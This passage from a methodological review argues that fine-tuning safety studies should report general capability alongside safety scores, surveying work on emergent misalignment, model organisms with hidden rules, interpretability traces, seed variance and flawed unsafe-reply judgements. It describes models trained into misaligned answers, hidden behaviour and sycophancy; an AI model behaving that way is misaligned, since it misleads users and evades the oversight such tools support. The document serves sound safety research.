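Two other groups offer opinions but did not count studies. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, call capability "often neglected" in research on fine-tuning and safety. They mean mainly performance on the task being trained, which researchers need to know to choose sensible settings. Riemer and colleagues believe that practitioners rarely check general abilities, and say this could help explain why so many business projects with generative AI fail.

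A study that measures only safety can miss a larger loss of capability. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared public fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. On average, general capability fell by 9.5 points for Llama and 9.2 for Qwen, more than safety fell in either family. The Qwen versions also scored an average of 20.1 points worse on a measure of refusing harmless requests.

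### What a sample of studies reports

The studies below are hand-picked, so they show how reporting varies but not how often safety studies report capability loss. Several concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions (Betley and colleagues, 2025). Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Both groups measured how many of their models' replies made sense. This check catches gibberish, but each reply either passes or fails, so a model could become much less helpful while its replies still pass.

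*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. *Bioalignment* (2026) trained a Llama and a Qwen model to view biological systems more favourably. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) looked for ways to teach a model something useful without teaching it a bad disposition. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reduced harmful actions by Anthropic's Claude models, partly by training them on replies to users who faced ethical dilemmas.

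| Study | Training | Tests of general ability | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Insecure code | Knowledge; whether replies make sense | Not part of the count by Wang and colleagues |
| Turner and colleagues | Bad medical, financial and sports advice | Whether replies make sense | Not part of the count |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | False answers, Qwen3.6-27B | General capability, including MMLU | Little loss compared with models trained on true answers |
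| Baines and colleagues | Midtraining, then fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air | MMLU, IFEval, prediction of web text, coherence of preferences | MMLU largely unchanged from the original model; IFEval slightly lower in two of three set-ups; preferences less coherent |
| *Bioalignment* | Texts favourable to biological systems, Llama and Qwen | MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and two school science tests | −2.4 to +1.3 points from the original models |
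| Azarbal and colleagues | Bad medical advice, Qwen3-8B; common divisors, Gemma 2B | Only arithmetic related to the training task | Related arithmetic improved |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Ethical advice, stories and documents about values, Claude models | None among the results discussed | None given |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Philosophy of impermanence, Qwen3-32B | None | −24 points on GPQA in the re-test by de la Fuente and Conmy |

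Nie and colleagues, whose training on survey answers cost little capability, also published scores from before and after.

In the table, only the re-test scores come from a test that needs long written reasoning. *Bioalignment* concludes that its training did not degrade standard capabilities, but all five of its tests offer fixed answer options. Joshi and colleagues' experiments showed that such tests can miss most of the damage. The small score changes in *Bioalignment* are good evidence that the models kept their knowledge, but weak evidence about their other capabilities.

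Standard tests can also miss a loss of consistency in a model's choices. Baines and colleagues measured whether a model's choices between outcomes formed a coherent set of preferences, and whether those choices stayed the same when the options were swapped. Both measures dropped after midtraining, although the knowledge score barely changed.

In the experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the capability scores help to rule out confusion as an explanation for the models' misaligned answers. Misaligned answers to general questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the mathematics answers in training became more wrong. If the models had also lost much of their general ability, some of those answers could have been signs of confusion. MMLU was slightly lower after some of the trivia training, at 68.9%, but the dips did not follow how wrong the training answers were. The researchers had the model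 write the wrong training answers itself, which may be one reason the training did so little damage to its capability, but they did not test this.

The post by Kutasov and colleagues covers rates of misaligned behaviour, knowledge of Anthropic's written values and automated audits. Anthropic has applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and presumably tests those models thoroughly. Those tests would not show how much each technique reduces capability by itself, because production models also go through a lot of other training.

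### Broken answers that count as unsafe

Leaving out capability tests can make the safety result wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They tried four LoRA configurations for each pair of model and dataset, training for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from four sets of safety questions and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, to judge the replies.

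One dataset, ARC, supplied 2,201 multiple-choice school science questions for training, each with a single letter as its answer. The table shows the most accurate version of each model. The last column is for SafeLoRA, which tries to preserve safety by adjusting the LoRA correction after training.

| Model | ARC accuracy before | ARC accuracy after | Replies judged unsafe before | Replies judged unsafe after | Judged unsafe with SafeLoRA |
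|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.3% | 68.6% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4% | 85.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 35.8% | 18.6% |

By these figures, fine-tuning on a few thousand science questions made Qwen3-8B five times as likely to give an unsafe reply, but the team found that many of the replies were single letters. The models were answering requests for dangerous information in the format of their training data, and Llama Guard judged many of these letters unsafe. The team considers "safe" the better verdict, since a single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime. A separate category for replies that answer nothing would be more informative, because a model that gives them isn't refusing responsibly either.

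Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not separate the false alarms from any real loss of safety, so the true size of the change is unknown. The error could also make a model look safer than it is. They saw the same problem in models trained on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions. One Llama model answered "FALSE" to a request for help hiding evidence of a murder. After BoolQ training, the share of Qwen3-4B's replies judged unsafe fell from 27.0% to 5.2%. If most of its replies after training were a single word, this apparent gain in safety is no better evidence than the apparent loss after ARC.

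The problem also affects comparisons of remedies. SafeLoRA seems to have cut Qwen3-4B's unsafe replies from 48.7% to 5.8%. In the Llama models, however, SafeLoRA also made replies more coherent after this kind of training. Some of its apparent safety benefit may therefore come from models writing in sentences again.

The team recommends always measuring the perplexity of replies to safety questions. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure it. In the Qwen3-4B models, higher perplexity was associated with more unsafe verdicts. Perplexity is an indirect measure, though, because sensible text can also be unusual. The share of replies that contain only a letter or a word would be easier to interpret, and a short program could calculate it.

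### How far the procedure moves a safety score

Even when a model's answers are readable, its safety score depends on choices that papers may treat as unimportant. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, with 14,624 examples each. They repeated every run with five random seeds and tested the model after each of five epochs on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests.

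Fine-tuning made both models comply with more harmful requests in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The largest gap was between Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs, which complied with 73% of requests under one seed and 82% under another. That is a difference of about 40 requests between runs with identical data and settings. A study that trained one model with a remedy and one without could easily mistake a gap of this size for a benefit of the remedy.

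The result can also depend on when researchers stop training. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose or stayed elevated as training continued. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that unsafe replies generally became more common in the first two epochs and less common later. Vishnubhotla's team used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also found that the choice of test questions can reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set.

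As a control, Fraser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly prompts, then trained it on its own answers with the same procedure. The resulting models complied with far fewer harmful requests than the ones trained on the datasets' original answers. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer than before training. Most of the damage therefore came from the datasets' answers rather than the training procedure. This agrees with the evidence on capability, where training a model on its own answers usually does less harm than training it on another writer's.

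They did not test general capability, but they explain why a safety score needs a capability test alongside it. A model that refused every request would have a perfect safety score and be useless.

### What damage does to studies of a model's internals

Many researchers build model organisms to test interpretability tools, which are meant to find a model's hidden behaviour from its internal activity. Wang and colleagues examined whether lost capability affects such tests. They used 80 published versions of Gemma 2 2B, each trained by SFT to follow a hidden rule when making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. On MT-Bench, a test of chat replies, these models kept 85.7% of the original model's score. Some could no longer explain their decisions because they had learned to answer with one word.

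The team then installed the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The new models recovered significantly on MT-Bench and MMLU. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, also became better at revealing the hidden rule, and it improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

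A second set of 19 models, built on OLMo 2 1B, showed a similar pattern. The logit lens worked better on models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.76) and higher MT-Bench scores (0.61). These correlations come from small models whose training methods also differed in other ways, but they suggest that a tool that fails on a model organism with reduced capability may succeed on a model that has the same hidden behaviour without the capability loss.

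Narrow training can also make an interpretability tool look better than it is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. This difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, decoding the difference produced words such as "culinary".

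An AI agent that had access to these differences and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces, so a tool that succeeds on these organisms might fail on a model whose bad behaviour arose during broader training.

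Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. To test this, they took the average difference $\bar\delta$ and replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along it with the original model's value:

$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $P$ keeps only its component along $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. The replacement made all three models tested worse at predicting their training documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, while the result for Gemma was unclear. In Qwen and Llama, then, the trace was a constant bias towards the training subject that caused a small capability loss on ordinary text.

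Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training documents was enough to make a substantial difference. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model. The team recommends adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default, because some organisms trained with it lost chat quality. The source of the added text may explain the difference, since adding Qwen3-32B's own replies preserved its reasoning in the re-test, while adding another model's replies did not.

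An August 2025 post, *Narrow finetuning is different*, lists these traces among several limits of narrow experiments. The loss on a narrow dataset doesn't cover most of a model's behaviour, so strange side effects can appear that broader training would have corrected. Narrow training also makes the trained subject unnaturally prominent in the model's activity. The post suggests that narrowly trained behaviour may be fragile too, which is consistent with the model organisms that lost their hidden behaviour after a little ordinary training. A capability test would detect some of the side effects, but not the prominence or the fragility.

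### When a study can do without the tests

A study of how a behaviour arises may not need a model that anyone would deploy. A somewhat damaged model can still show that a certain kind of data can produce a certain behaviour, provided its answers make sense and a model trained on comparable harmless data behaves normally. *Narrow finetuning is different* gives further reasons to value such experiments: a good theory of an effect can justify applying it to other kinds of training, some customers fine-tune commercial models on narrow data, and future misaligned models might also have prominent, fragile goals.

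One reader of the post objected that all training after pretraining is narrow, including at the leading companies. Another replied that narrowness is a matter of degree and that researchers' datasets are much narrower.

A targeted check can sometimes be more useful than a general benchmark. Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which users proposed correct answers and the assistant always agreed. They then measured how often the model agreed with wrong answers, counting only questions it answered correctly when asked plainly. This kept them from mistaking a forgotten fact, such as a country's capital, for sycophancy. MMLU would have been less useful here because it would not show which of the test questions the model could still answer.

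General capability tests matter more when a paper claims that training made a model safer. Harmful actions by an AI agent often take several steps, so a model can appear safer because it has become less able to carry them out. In the re-test of Qwen3-32B, the model still rarely took harmful actions when replay had preserved its reasoning, which makes the original safety claim more convincing.

### A minimal report

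The evidence supports a short list of measurements for any safety study that fine-tunes a model and draws conclusions from how it behaves.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The untouched model, tested in the same session | Differences between test sessions can look like effects of training |
| A knowledge test, such as MMLU | It detects broad damage, but is often the last score to fall |
| A long-reasoning test, such as GPQA Diamond or MATH-500 | Reasoning can collapse while knowledge scores hold |
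| An instruction-following test, such as IFEval | It often falls when knowledge does not, and many safety tests depend on it |
| The parse rate on every test, including the safety test | Single letters can count as unsafe replies |
| Several random seeds, with the spread of results | Harmful compliance varied from 73% to 82% between seeds |
| A control trained on harmless data | It separates the effect of the behaviour from the effect of the training |

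All the scores should come from the checkpoint that produced the safety result, since both safety and capability can change from one epoch to the next. The control dataset should match the main dataset in size, answer length and format, and the same model should write the answers for both. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the format or from which model wrote the answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues came close to this in their experiments on single facts, where the true and false versions of a dataset differed only in the claim they taught.

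Most of the cost comes from the extra training runs. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are expensive for large models, and ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model may be more valuable than one run each of five models. The capability tests cost less, since a few hundred questions are enough to detect a loss as large as Qwen3-32B's.
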